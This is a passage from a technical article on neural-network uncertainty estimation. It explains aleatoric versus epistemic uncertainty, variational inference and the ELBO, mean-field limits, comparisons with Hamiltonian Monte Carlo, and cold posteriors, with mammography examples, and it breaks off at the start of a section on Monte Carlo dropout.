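# Uncertainty estimates from variational inference and stochastic pruning in neural networks, and whether they separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty

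## Two kinds of uncertainty and what a network must report

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how wrong each prediction might be. In one popular family of methods for neural networks, the user runs the network many times on the same input, each time with randomly drawn weights or with some weights randomly removed, and measures how much the predictions vary.

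Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain, for the given inputs, no matter how much training data one had. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data could reduce it. A single confidence figure may not show which kind is present, and what to do next often depends on which it is.

### What a trained network outputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs on a set of examples are close to the known answers. The weights then stay fixed, so in ordinary use the same input always produces the same output.

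In classification the answer is one of several classes. The last layer produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In classification, a softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In regression, the simplest network predicts a quantity, such as a temperature, as a single number with no indication of error. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the usual extension, which adds a second output so that the network produces a mean and a variance. The prediction is then a bell curve whose width can differ from input to input.

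Entropy summarizes a list of probabilities as one number, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of one bit and a 90–10 prediction about 0.47 bits. A network is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the predictions it makes at 30% confidence turn out right. Calibration is measured over many predictions and guarantees little about any one of them. For example, a screening network that gave every woman the average cancer rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish women who have cancer from those who don't.

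A softmax output of 0.95 estimates how likely a class is, but it doesn't show how well the data support that estimate. Many users conflate the two by reading the output as the network's confidence in its own answer. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that a single probabilistic model captures the noise in the outcome but not the uncertainty about its own probabilities. In an example from *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024), ten separately trained networks all give an image a probability of 0.3 of belonging to some class. The class is unlikely, but the estimate of 0.3 looks reliable. If five of the networks had instead given 0.05 and five had given 0.55, the average would still be 0.3, but it would deserve little weight. A user with only one of the networks cannot tell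 these situations apart.

The problem is worse far from the training data. With two classes, softmax depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Nothing in ordinary training limits the gap where there are no examples. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) includes a sketch in which a point receives probability 1 because the fitted curve keeps rising beyond the last data point. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero, almost always give high-confidence predictions far enough from the data.

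The complaint about softmax confidence is easy to overstate. A standard test measures how well an uncertainty score picks out out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the network was trained on. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Pure guessing gives 50%. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found that plain softmax confidence reaches 75% to 99% across image datasets and network designs, and that purpose-built methods typically add only 1 to 5 points. They also note that "far away" in the ReLU proof means multiplying an input by a large factor, whereas pixel values in real images are bounded. Part of their explanation is that a deep network keeps mainly the features that separate its training classes. An unfamiliar image activates those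 features weakly or in unusual combinations, which tends to pull the softmax output away from the extremes.

More recent results are less favourable to the single network, at least on this task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The single network was highly competitive at choosing which familiar images to abstain on, but it was clearly worse than a deep ensemble at detecting images from very different datasets. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks of the same design trained from different random starting points. Pearce and colleagues used datasets with little aleatoric uncertainty, so few familiar images were ambiguous enough to get low confidence alongside the unfamiliar ones. Where both sorts of image occur, a low softmax probability might indicate either, whatever the AUROC.

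### A disputed scan and an unfamiliar scanner

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard account of the distinction in machine learning. It compares the toss of a coin with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but the uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary can remove it. The uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric, since further study would not remove it.

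Breast screening provides examples of both kinds of uncertainty. In Britain, two readers examine every mammogram. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for five screening services. Three of them sent only disagreements to an arbitration panel, and these made up between 2.7% and 3.9% of their screens. If one of these scans was made on familiar equipment, resembles many in the training set and is compatible with either verdict, a network's output should settle near 0.5 and stay there even as it trains on more scans like it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and Valdenegro-Toro lists disagreement between annotators among its sources.

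Disagreement between experts suggests aleatoric uncertainty but doesn't prove it. The AI system that Kelly and colleagues evaluated flagged 25% of the cancers that the original screening had missed and that were found before the next round. Some of the screening images evidently contained information that the readers had not used.

A clear scan from a make of machine absent from the training data illustrates the other kind of uncertainty. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) trained networks to sort mammograms into dense and non-dense breasts. The network trained on images from Hologic machines separated the two classes almost perfectly on new Hologic images, with an area under the curve (the same measure as above) of 0.98. On images from General Electric machines it scored 0.56, barely better than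 chance. Five more networks trained on fresh Hologic data all scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic images, so bad luck in training does not explain the drop. The drop was smaller on Siemens images, where the first network scored 0.90. The study measured accuracy but not the networks' uncertainty, so it shows that performance can fall sharply on an unfamiliar machine but not whether any uncertainty method would have flagged the problem.

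The study does support the remedy. A network trained on equal numbers of images from all three makes did best overall, although its training set and the Hologic set each included 2,169 women. It was still weaker on General Electric images than a network trained on those alone. The useful data were examples of the kind that had been missing, and a report of high epistemic uncertainty ought to point a user towards such examples.

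The two cases call for different actions. More scans like the disputed one will not resolve it, so the clinic can either defer by sending the case to a panel or decide anyway and accept the risk. For the unfamiliar scanner, the clinic should collect labelled images from that machine and retrain the network, with human readers interpreting the machine's scans in the meantime. Hüllermeier and Waegeman connect the distinction to the established practices of classification with a reject option and active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples whose labels would be most useful. They also concede, as Bayesian statisticians often argue, that the source of the uncertainty might not matter at all if someone must decide now and can neither defer nor investigate.

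### What the split is relative to

Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish three sources of uncertainty in a prediction. The first is aleatoric, because even someone who knew the true probability of every outcome for a given input could not say which outcome will occur. The other two are epistemic. One is the gap between the true probabilities and the best model in the chosen class, and the other is the gap between that best model and the one training found. They argue that large neural networks are so flexible that the gap between the best model and the truth can roughly be ignored. The gap left by imperfect training remains, and it tends to be large when data are sparse.

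The distinction assumes fixed inputs, possible outcomes, class of models and source of data. If any of these changes, uncertainty that was labelled aleatoric can become epistemic, or the reverse, and some of it can disappear. In one of their illustrations, two classes overlap when each case has a single measured feature but separate cleanly once a second is added. In the screening example, adding an ultrasound image for each woman could make some disputed cases clear, which would remove uncertainty that was aleatoric given the mammogram alone. But a model with more inputs needs more examples to fit, so its epistemic uncertainty would go up. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data".

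The new scanner changes the source of the data, which the definitions hold fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that when the source can change without notice, assessing uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible. Yet unfamiliar input is also the usual example of epistemic uncertainty and the most common test of whether a method captures it. Some of the later disputes over the definitions arise from this conflict.

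### Averaging over the networks the data leave open

The Bayesian approach keeps many networks in play where ordinary training keeps one. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weight settings chosen before looking at the data. The likelihood of a weight setting is the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the observed training answers. Multiply prior by likelihood, rescale so that the total is one, and the result is the posterior: the distribution over the weights after the training data have had their say. It is high for settings that were plausible to begin with and that also fit the data. To predict, one takes the prediction of every possible network and averages them, each weighted by its posterior probability. For an outcome $y$, an input $x$, weights $w$ and training data $\mathcal{D}$:

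$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw, \qquad p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)$$

In practice one draws a limited number of weight settings from the posterior and takes the plain average of their predictions.

The spread of the posterior represents epistemic uncertainty. With little data, many different networks remain plausible, and the posterior narrows as data accumulate. The averaged prediction alone is not enough to determine this spread. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. The averaged probability of heads is one half if every bias from 0 to 1 is equally probable, and it is also one half if the coin is known to be fair. To distinguish complete ignorance of the bias from exact knowledge of it, one has to look at the individual predictions before averaging them.

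For a realistic network, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, because the rescaling step requires an integral over every possible setting of what may be millions of weights. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, where closest means having the smallest KL divergence. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over a list of outcomes, the KL divergence is $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$, and for weights an integral replaces the sum. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the two distributions. With natural logarithms, it is 0.51 when $p$ is a fair coin and $q$ is a 90–10 coin, and 0.37 when they are swapped.

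Stochastic pruning can produce varied networks with less computation. Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, normally to make it smaller and faster. A mask of zeros and ones, one for each weight or unit, marks which to remove and which to keep. Ordinary pruning uses one fixed mask, but stochastic pruning draws a new mask for every run, with a separate removal probability for each weight, so one trained network can produce many smaller ones. These smaller networks may not resemble draws from a posterior.

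Deep ensembles get their variety by training several networks separately, typically five, and every prediction requires running all of them. Gillis and Trappenberg rate ensembles the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, which makes them the natural baseline for methods that need less computation.

### Three jobs

A method of this kind has to sample plausible networks. Their predictions should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ where the data do not, as they ideally would on the General Electric scans. Random variation is easy to produce, and much of it may be unrelated to what the data leave undetermined.

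It then has to separate the disagreement between the sampled networks from the noise each one predicts, using formulas that turn a set of predictions into an aleatoric and an epistemic number. These numbers are hard to check because no one can observe a prediction's true epistemic uncertainty. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier note that researchers therefore judge the numbers indirectly, by how well they work for tasks such as abstaining, detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing which examples to label.

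A network must also turn its uncertainty estimate into a guarantee. A wide spread of answers is a reason to doubt them, but a narrow spread is not enough to show that they are accurate. A guarantee gives a limit on the error, or a set of answers that contains the right one, along with the probability that this holds and the data it covers. If the guarantee covers only new images from the same source as the old ones, it no longer applies once a clinic changes its scanner.

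## Fitting a distribution over the weights by variational inference

Variational inference has to minimize the KL divergence from a posterior that nobody can compute. Rearranging the formula for the divergence makes this possible.

### The evidence lower bound

Let $q(w)$ be the approximating distribution over the weights. Substituting Bayes' rule into the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] + \log p(\mathcal{D})$$

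where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over weights drawn from $q$. The last term, the log of the "evidence", contains the intractable integral, but it is the same for every $q$. Moving the other terms across gives

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big)$$

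A KL divergence is never negative, so the bracketed quantity cannot exceed the log evidence and is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the ELBO by changing $q$ lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO involves only the likelihood, the prior and $q$, all of which are available.

The first term of the ELBO is higher when $q$ favors weights that fit the data. Maximizing it alone would shrink $q$ onto the single best-fitting network, as in ordinary training. The second term lowers the ELBO as $q$ moves away from the prior or becomes much narrower than it. For a model with one weight, a standard normal prior, and $n$ observations that each equal the weight plus noise of variance 1, the ELBO is largest when $q$ has variance $1/(n+1)$, which is also the exact posterior variance. This variance is 0.5 after one observation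 and about 0.01 after a hundred. The epistemic uncertainty shrinks because the likelihood term grows with each new example, while the prior counts only once.

The usual choice for a neural network is the mean-field approximation, which gives each weight its own Gaussian, independent of the others. Training then finds a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, twice as many numbers as when each weight has a single value.

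### Training with random weights

Hinton and van Camp fitted distributions to network weights in this way as early as 1993, but for years the approach worked only on a few simple designs. Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) introduced a version based on random draws that applies to most networks. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, removed a bias from Graves's gradients and allowed priors that are not Gaussian. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, works as follows:

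1. Choose a prior. Give each weight a mean $\mu$ and a number $\rho$, and set its standard deviation to $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$, which is always positive.
2. Take a minibatch, a small random part of the training data. For each weight, draw $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and set $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$.
3. Run the minibatch through the network with these weights. The loss is $-\log p(\text{minibatch} \mid w)$ plus a share of $\log q(w) - \log p(w)$.
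4. Compute how the loss changes with each $\mu$ and $\rho$, and move both a small step in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a new minibatch and new noise until the loss stops improving.
6. To predict, draw several complete sets of weights and run the network once with each. Keep the separate predictions as well as their average.

Reparameterization writes each sampled weight as $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, so a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 takes the value 0.38 when $\varepsilon$ is −1.2. All the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, which has no trainable parameters, so the gradients for $\mu$ and $\sigma$ can be computed in the usual way. Apart from the prior's contribution, the gradient for $\sigma$ is the ordinary gradient for the weight multiplied by $\varepsilon$. Averaged over many draws, it is large where the loss curves steeply, meaning that small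 changes to the weight spoil the fit. Training narrows the distributions of those weights, while the distributions of weights that hardly affect the fit stay about as wide as the prior.

The random draws make the gradients noisy. The simplest implementation draws one set of weights for a whole minibatch, so every example shares the same noise and a larger minibatch does little to average it out. Drawing separate weights for every example would fix this but would take much more computation.

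The local reparameterization trick, which Kingma, Salimans and Welling published in 2015, achieves the same effect with less computation in a fully connected layer. Each unit in the layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs $x_i$. If the weights are independent Gaussians, the sum is also Gaussian, with mean $\sum_i x_i \mu_i$ and variance $\sum_i x_i^2 \sigma_i^2$, so the algorithm can draw the sum directly. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, this takes 1,000 random numbers per example instead of the million needed to draw the weights. The trick is not exact for convolutional or recurrent layers, which use the same weight several times on one example.

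Flipout works for those layers too. It draws one set of deviations from the means and flips their signs in a different random pattern for each example. *Bayesian neural networks for weak solution of PDEs with uncertainty quantification* (2021) explains that the deviations must be independent and symmetric around zero, so that a flipped deviation is as likely as the original. Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) found in *Flipout* that the gradient noise falls in proportion to the minibatch size, the best possible rate, in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

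### The prior, the KL weight and the number of draws

Blundell and colleagues tested their method, Bayes by Backprop, on the MNIST handwritten digits, and its error rate depended heavily on the prior. In a network with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 1,200 units each, ordinary training misclassified 1.88% of test digits. Bayes by Backprop misclassified 2.04% with a Gaussian prior. With a prior that mixes a wide and a very narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero, it misclassified 1.32%, about the same as dropout at 1.36%. Each training step of Bayes by Backprop took around twice as long as one with dropout.

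Blundell and colleagues also tried adjusting the prior during training, which made the results worse. The prior has few parameters and adapts quickly, so it fit the poor initial weights and then penalized moving away from them.

A prior that seems reasonable for each weight can imply extreme outputs for the network. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the example of standard normal priors on a network with four hidden layers of 50 units. Before any data are observed, the network's output has a standard deviation of about 1,000, while the targets typically vary by about 1. They avoid this by dividing the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer.

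The "share" in step 3 of the algorithm is $1/M$ when there are $M$ minibatches, so that the prior counts once per pass through the data. Blundell and colleagues preferred to put about half of the total weight on the first minibatch, half of the remainder on the second, and so on. Both schemes leave the overall objective unchanged, but many researchers change it by multiplying the whole KL term by a weight $\lambda$ below 1. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth et al., 2020) lists published values of $\lambda$ from 1/2 down to 1/100,000.

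The weight $\lambda$ directly affects epistemic uncertainty. In the one-weight model with 100 observations, setting $\lambda$ to 1/10 reduces the variance from 1/101 to 1/1,001, as if there had been 1,000 observations. A user who tunes $\lambda$ for accuracy therefore also changes the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, usually without checking that estimate against anything.

One draw per step is often enough in training, but the number of draws matters more in prediction. If predictions follow a bell curve, a standard deviation computed from 10 draws is typically off by about 24%, and one from 50 draws by about 10%. More draws reduce this error, but they cannot correct $q$ if it has the wrong shape.

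### What independent weights leave out

The mean-field approximation gets the posterior's shape wrong whenever the weights are dependent. For example, a model that predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ might have an exact posterior in which each weight has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Such a posterior can arise when most training inputs lie in the direction $(1,-1)$, because those inputs constrain the difference between the weights but barely constrain their sum.

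When $q$ is a pair of independent Gaussians with the correct means and with variances $s_1$ and $s_2$, its divergence from this posterior is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(\Lambda_{ii}\, s_i - \log s_i\big) + \text{constant}, \qquad \Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $s_i = 1/\Lambda_{ii} = 1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, the variance each weight would have if the other were known exactly. For a linear model, the variance of the prediction at an input $x$ is $x^\top \Sigma x$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weights. The last column of the table uses independent Gaussians with the correct variance of 1 for each weight, which is what minimizing the KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order gives.

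| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field fit | Independent weights, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |

At $(1,1)$, the direction the data hardly cover, the mean-field variance is a tenth of the exact value, while at $(1,-1)$ it is nearly twice the exact value. Variational inference is overconfident about the individual weights here, as textbooks often describe it, but not about every prediction. It also gives both inputs the same variance, although the exact variances differ by a factor of 19, and this is the worse problem for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Making the Gaussians wider raises both variances but does not restore their ranking.

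### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

Networks are more flexible than this linear model, so they might avoid the problem. Blundell and colleagues showed an encouraging plot in which the range of predictions widened beyond the ends of the training data. Foong and colleagues examined gaps within the data, where a good method should also be less certain.

"On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks" proves a limit for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and independent Gaussian weights. If two inputs lie on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a third lies between them and closer to the origin than either, the output variance at the third cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the other two. The same holds for certain lines parallel to a coordinate axis. A network that is confident at two clusters of data placed like this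 must therefore also be confident between them, whatever the prior or the optimizer.

The proof holds the first layer fixed, so the output is a sum of independent random weights, each multiplied by its unit's activation. The variance of the output is then a sum of squared activations with positive coefficients, which curves upwards and cannot form a hump between two low points. A hump needs negative covariances between weights, which independence rules out. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates this with two hidden units. The fitted line can bend in various places between two data points and still pass through both, but only if the weights change together. If they vary independently, any randomness that moves the middle of the line also moves it off the data.

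To check that predictions should be uncertain in the gap between two clusters of data, Foong and colleagues compared the mean-field fit with two references. The first was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior. If HMC runs long enough, the positions the particle visits are draws from the true posterior. The second was a Gaussian process, which is the limit of a Bayesian network as its layers become infinitely wide and can be calculated exactly. The two references agreed closely, and both were much less certain in the gap than at the clusters, whereas the mean-field network was equally confident in both places.

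The theoretical limit does not apply to networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that some such network with independent Gaussian weights can match any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired. In their experiments, however, training did not find these solutions. The standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When they started training from a network with the right uncertainty in the gap, maximizing the ELBO removed that uncertainty. So the objective is at least partly responsible for the failure, along with the family of distributions.

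*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) is more optimistic. It stresses the theorem's conditions and shows a network with three hidden layers of 100 units whose predictions are visibly less certain between clusters after mean-field training. This example shows that deep mean-field networks can be less certain between clusters, but Foong and colleagues' results show that they often aren't.

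This failure can make active learning worse than choosing examples at random. In an experiment on 14 measurements from naval propulsion systems, Foong and colleagues started with five labelled examples and added 50 more one at a time, each time choosing the one where the model's variance was highest. They scaled the data so that always predicting zero gives an error of about 1. For the Gaussian process that corresponds to one hidden layer, choosing by variance gave an error of 0.04, against 0.12 for choosing at random. For the mean-field network with one hidden layer, it gave 0.94, against 0.15 at random. The points selected by the network's variance were far from the centre, and whole clusters nearer to it were left out. With four hidden layers, the network's error was 0.31 by variance and 0.32 at random, so choosing by variance made almost no difference.

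### Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

These are small regression problems, and an image classifier might behave differently. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used 512 specialized processors and as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. They also measured how closely methods that need less computation matched the HMC predictions. "Agreement" in the table is the share of test images on which a method picks the same class as HMC. "Distance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one run with the others.

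| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

Mean-field inference comes closer to the HMC predictions than a single network does, but not as close as a deep ensemble, which is not designed to approximate a posterior. The four sampling methods in the study that need less compute than HMC also came closer. A mean-field Gaussian has a single peak, whereas the posterior has a complicated shape with many separate-looking regions of good networks. The members of an ensemble can land in different regions.

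The last column shows that matching the posterior more closely does not always give better results. On images with added blur, noise and similar damage, HMC was no more accurate than a single network and clearly less accurate than both approximations. A clinic worried about a change of scanner could reasonably prefer one of the approximations. HMC was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting images from two other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.853 on one and 0.881 against 0.853 on the other. That test used the confidence of the averaged prediction, so it provides little information about the epistemic part alone.

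Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no one can prove HMC has explored the whole posterior. Their separate HMC runs did not fully mix in weight space, though the runs' predictions mostly matched. HMC is the best available reference for networks of this size, but its accuracy is uncertain.

### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel and colleagues had expressed a more basic doubt, that the exact posterior might not be worth approximating. They raised the posterior to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a "temperature". Setting $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and lower temperatures sharpen it, as if every training example and the prior had counted $1/T$ times. On CIFAR-10, the averaged predictions at $T = 1$ were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way, but they improved markedly once $T$ fell below 1/10. For a network that classified film reviews, the best temperatures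 lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

This "cold posterior" effect is a problem for Bayesian methods because, if the model and prior are right, overcounting the data should make predictions worse on average. Wenzel and colleagues tested several explanations. Their sampler matched HMC on small problems, and neither minibatch noise nor the limited number of samples could account for the effect. The prior seemed a more likely cause. Networks drawn from it tended to assign almost all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing any data. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

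Izmailov and colleagues traced the effect mainly to data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image). The copies carry extra information that the likelihood doesn't count, so some sharpening may be justified. When they switched augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. The film-review result is harder to explain, since that network was trained without augmentation. For that network, Izmailov and colleagues found with HMC that $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood, which contradicts the earlier result.

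Another explanation is that the labels are cleaner than the likelihood assumes, because the builders of image collections often discard pictures on which annotators disagree. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) credits Aitchison with this proposal but notes that such curation explains only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced cold posteriors with curation, data augmentation or the prior alone, so a single cause seems unlikely.

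The curation argument implies that overestimating aleatoric uncertainty leads to excess epistemic uncertainty. A model that assumes more label noise than there is learns too little from each example, so its posterior stays too wide. Lowering the temperature or the KL weight compensates for this in the averaged prediction, but it does not determine how much of either kind of uncertainty there was.

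### Larger networks

For years, variational inference was too slow or inaccurate for large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, changed this with an optimizer called IVON. It still fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, but it does not learn the standard deviation by a separate gradient step. It keeps a running estimate $h$ of how steeply the loss curves in each weight, which it gets by multiplying the ordinary gradient by $\varepsilon/\sigma$, and then sets

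$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h + \delta)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ represents the prior. In the one-weight model, $h$ is 1 and $\delta$ is $1/N$, and the formula returns the exact variance of $1/(N+1)$. The estimate of $h$ requires almost no extra work, so a training step costs about the same as one of Adam, the standard optimizer for large networks.

Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 773 million weights, from scratch with IVON and with a common version of Adam. IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6 and Adam 13.0, where lower perplexity means better prediction of text. On ImageNet photographs, a network with 26 million weights reached 77.5% accuracy with IVON, 75.2% with Adam and 76.6% with plain gradient descent. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.022 with IVON, 0.066 with Adam and 0.038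 with gradient descent.

Those ImageNet results average over 64 draws of the weights, so each prediction takes 64 runs of the network. Using only the mean weights gives almost the same accuracy, 77.3%, with a calibration error of 0.035. Much of the gain on ImageNet therefore comes from better training rather than sampling. Sampling mattered far more on a smaller version of the dataset, where it cut the calibration error from 0.150 to 0.019.

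*Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) replaces the ELBO. Maximizing the ELBO tends to fit one peak of a posterior and miss the others. Kim's method matches the slope of $\log q$ to the slope of the log posterior at randomly drawn weights, with a penalty that keeps each update small. The slope of the log posterior is easy to compute because it does not involve the intractable evidence.

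The largest test used a vision transformer, an image classifier with 305 million weights. Kim started from publicly available trained weights, centred the prior on them, and fitted the network to four smaller image collections. On photographs of pet breeds, Kim's method had an error of 7.7%, compared with 7.9% for ELBO training and 8.1% for an ordinary network. Its calibration error was 0.036, compared with 0.060 for ELBO training. On images of textures, its calibration error was 0.090, compared with 0.190 for ELBO training. Each step took 0.43 seconds instead of the 0.30 for ELBO training, but used 2.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 6.9. Kim's method had the better calibration throughout, but Monte Carlo dropout, which can also be interpreted as variational inference, gave a better likelihood on photographs of aircraft.

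The large experiments did not test the main theoretical advantage of Kim's objective, because they used one independent Gaussian per weight, and such a distribution has only one peak under any objective. The new objective also does not solve the correlation problem. In the two-weight example, matching slopes with independent Gaussians again gives a variance of 0.19, because the best slope for each weight depends on the same diagonal entry $\Lambda_{ii}$.

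The studies of IVON and Kim's method show that variational training can improve predictions at scale. But their main measures (accuracy, likelihood and calibration) depend only on the averaged prediction, so they cannot show whether the spread between draws is epistemic. Studies of large variational networks seldom test that directly.

### Treating only the last layer as random

A cheaper approach makes the split explicit. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, keep ordinary fixed weights everywhere except in the final layer. The fixed part turns an input into a list of features $\phi$, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. If its weights have covariance $S$ and the noise in the outcome has variance $\Sigma$, a regression network predicts with variance

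$$\phi^\top S\, \phi + \Sigma$$

The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. For regression, the ELBO has an exact formula, so neither training nor prediction requires random draws. For classification, Harrison and colleagues use a formula for a somewhat lower bound. Computation grows only with the square of the number of features, so $S$ can include the correlations between weights that a mean-field fit discards. In the two-weight example, it would recover 3.8 and 0.2. On very large problems, users may still drop these correlations. Hofman and colleagues kept the correlations within each class for CIFAR-10 but dropped them for ImageNet. For each prediction, they drew 100 sets of class scores to compute the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

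Because only one layer has a distribution over its weights, the formula treats the features as certain, although the network learned them from the same limited data. If the fixed layers map an image from an unfamiliar scanner to the same features as a familiar image, the epistemic term will be identical for both. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) argues that the method cannot properly predict uncertainty where data are sparse, because it captures only uncertainty that is linear in the learned features. The basic regression version also uses the same $\Sigma$ for every input, so it cannot mark one case as noisier than another.

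*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), from researchers at Google, addresses some of these limits. Its example is the time people spend watching a video, which often clusters around several values. A single bell curve centres on the average, where there may be almost no data, and has to be very wide to cover the clusters. The paper replaces the bell curve with a set of quantiles or bins and still computes both parts of the variance without sampling. It also constrains the fixed layers so that inputs that are far apart have features that are far apart, which allows the epistemic term to grow on unfamiliar inputs. Unusually for this line of work, the paper uses the epistemic term on its own, to choose which examples to label, and reports better accuracy with substantially fewer labels.

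## Sampling with fixed random masks: Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout is often the easiest sampling method to adopt, because many networks already train with dropout. Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout applies a random mask that sets some of the network's units to zero. Users normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, runs the network several times on the same input and takes the spread of the predictions as epistemic uncertainty. The masks are random, but the user usually picks a fixed probability of removing a unit.

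### Dropout training as variational inference

Setting a unit to zero has the same effect as setting every weight that leads out of it to zero, so a dropout network is a network with random weights. The weights leading out of a unit equal their trained values $m$ with probability $p$, the probability of keeping the unit, and are all zero with probability $1-p$. Gal and Ghahramani used this distribution as the approximating distribution $q$ in variational inference, with $m$ as the parameters to fit. They argued that dropout training with weight decay, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, approximately maximizes the ELBO.

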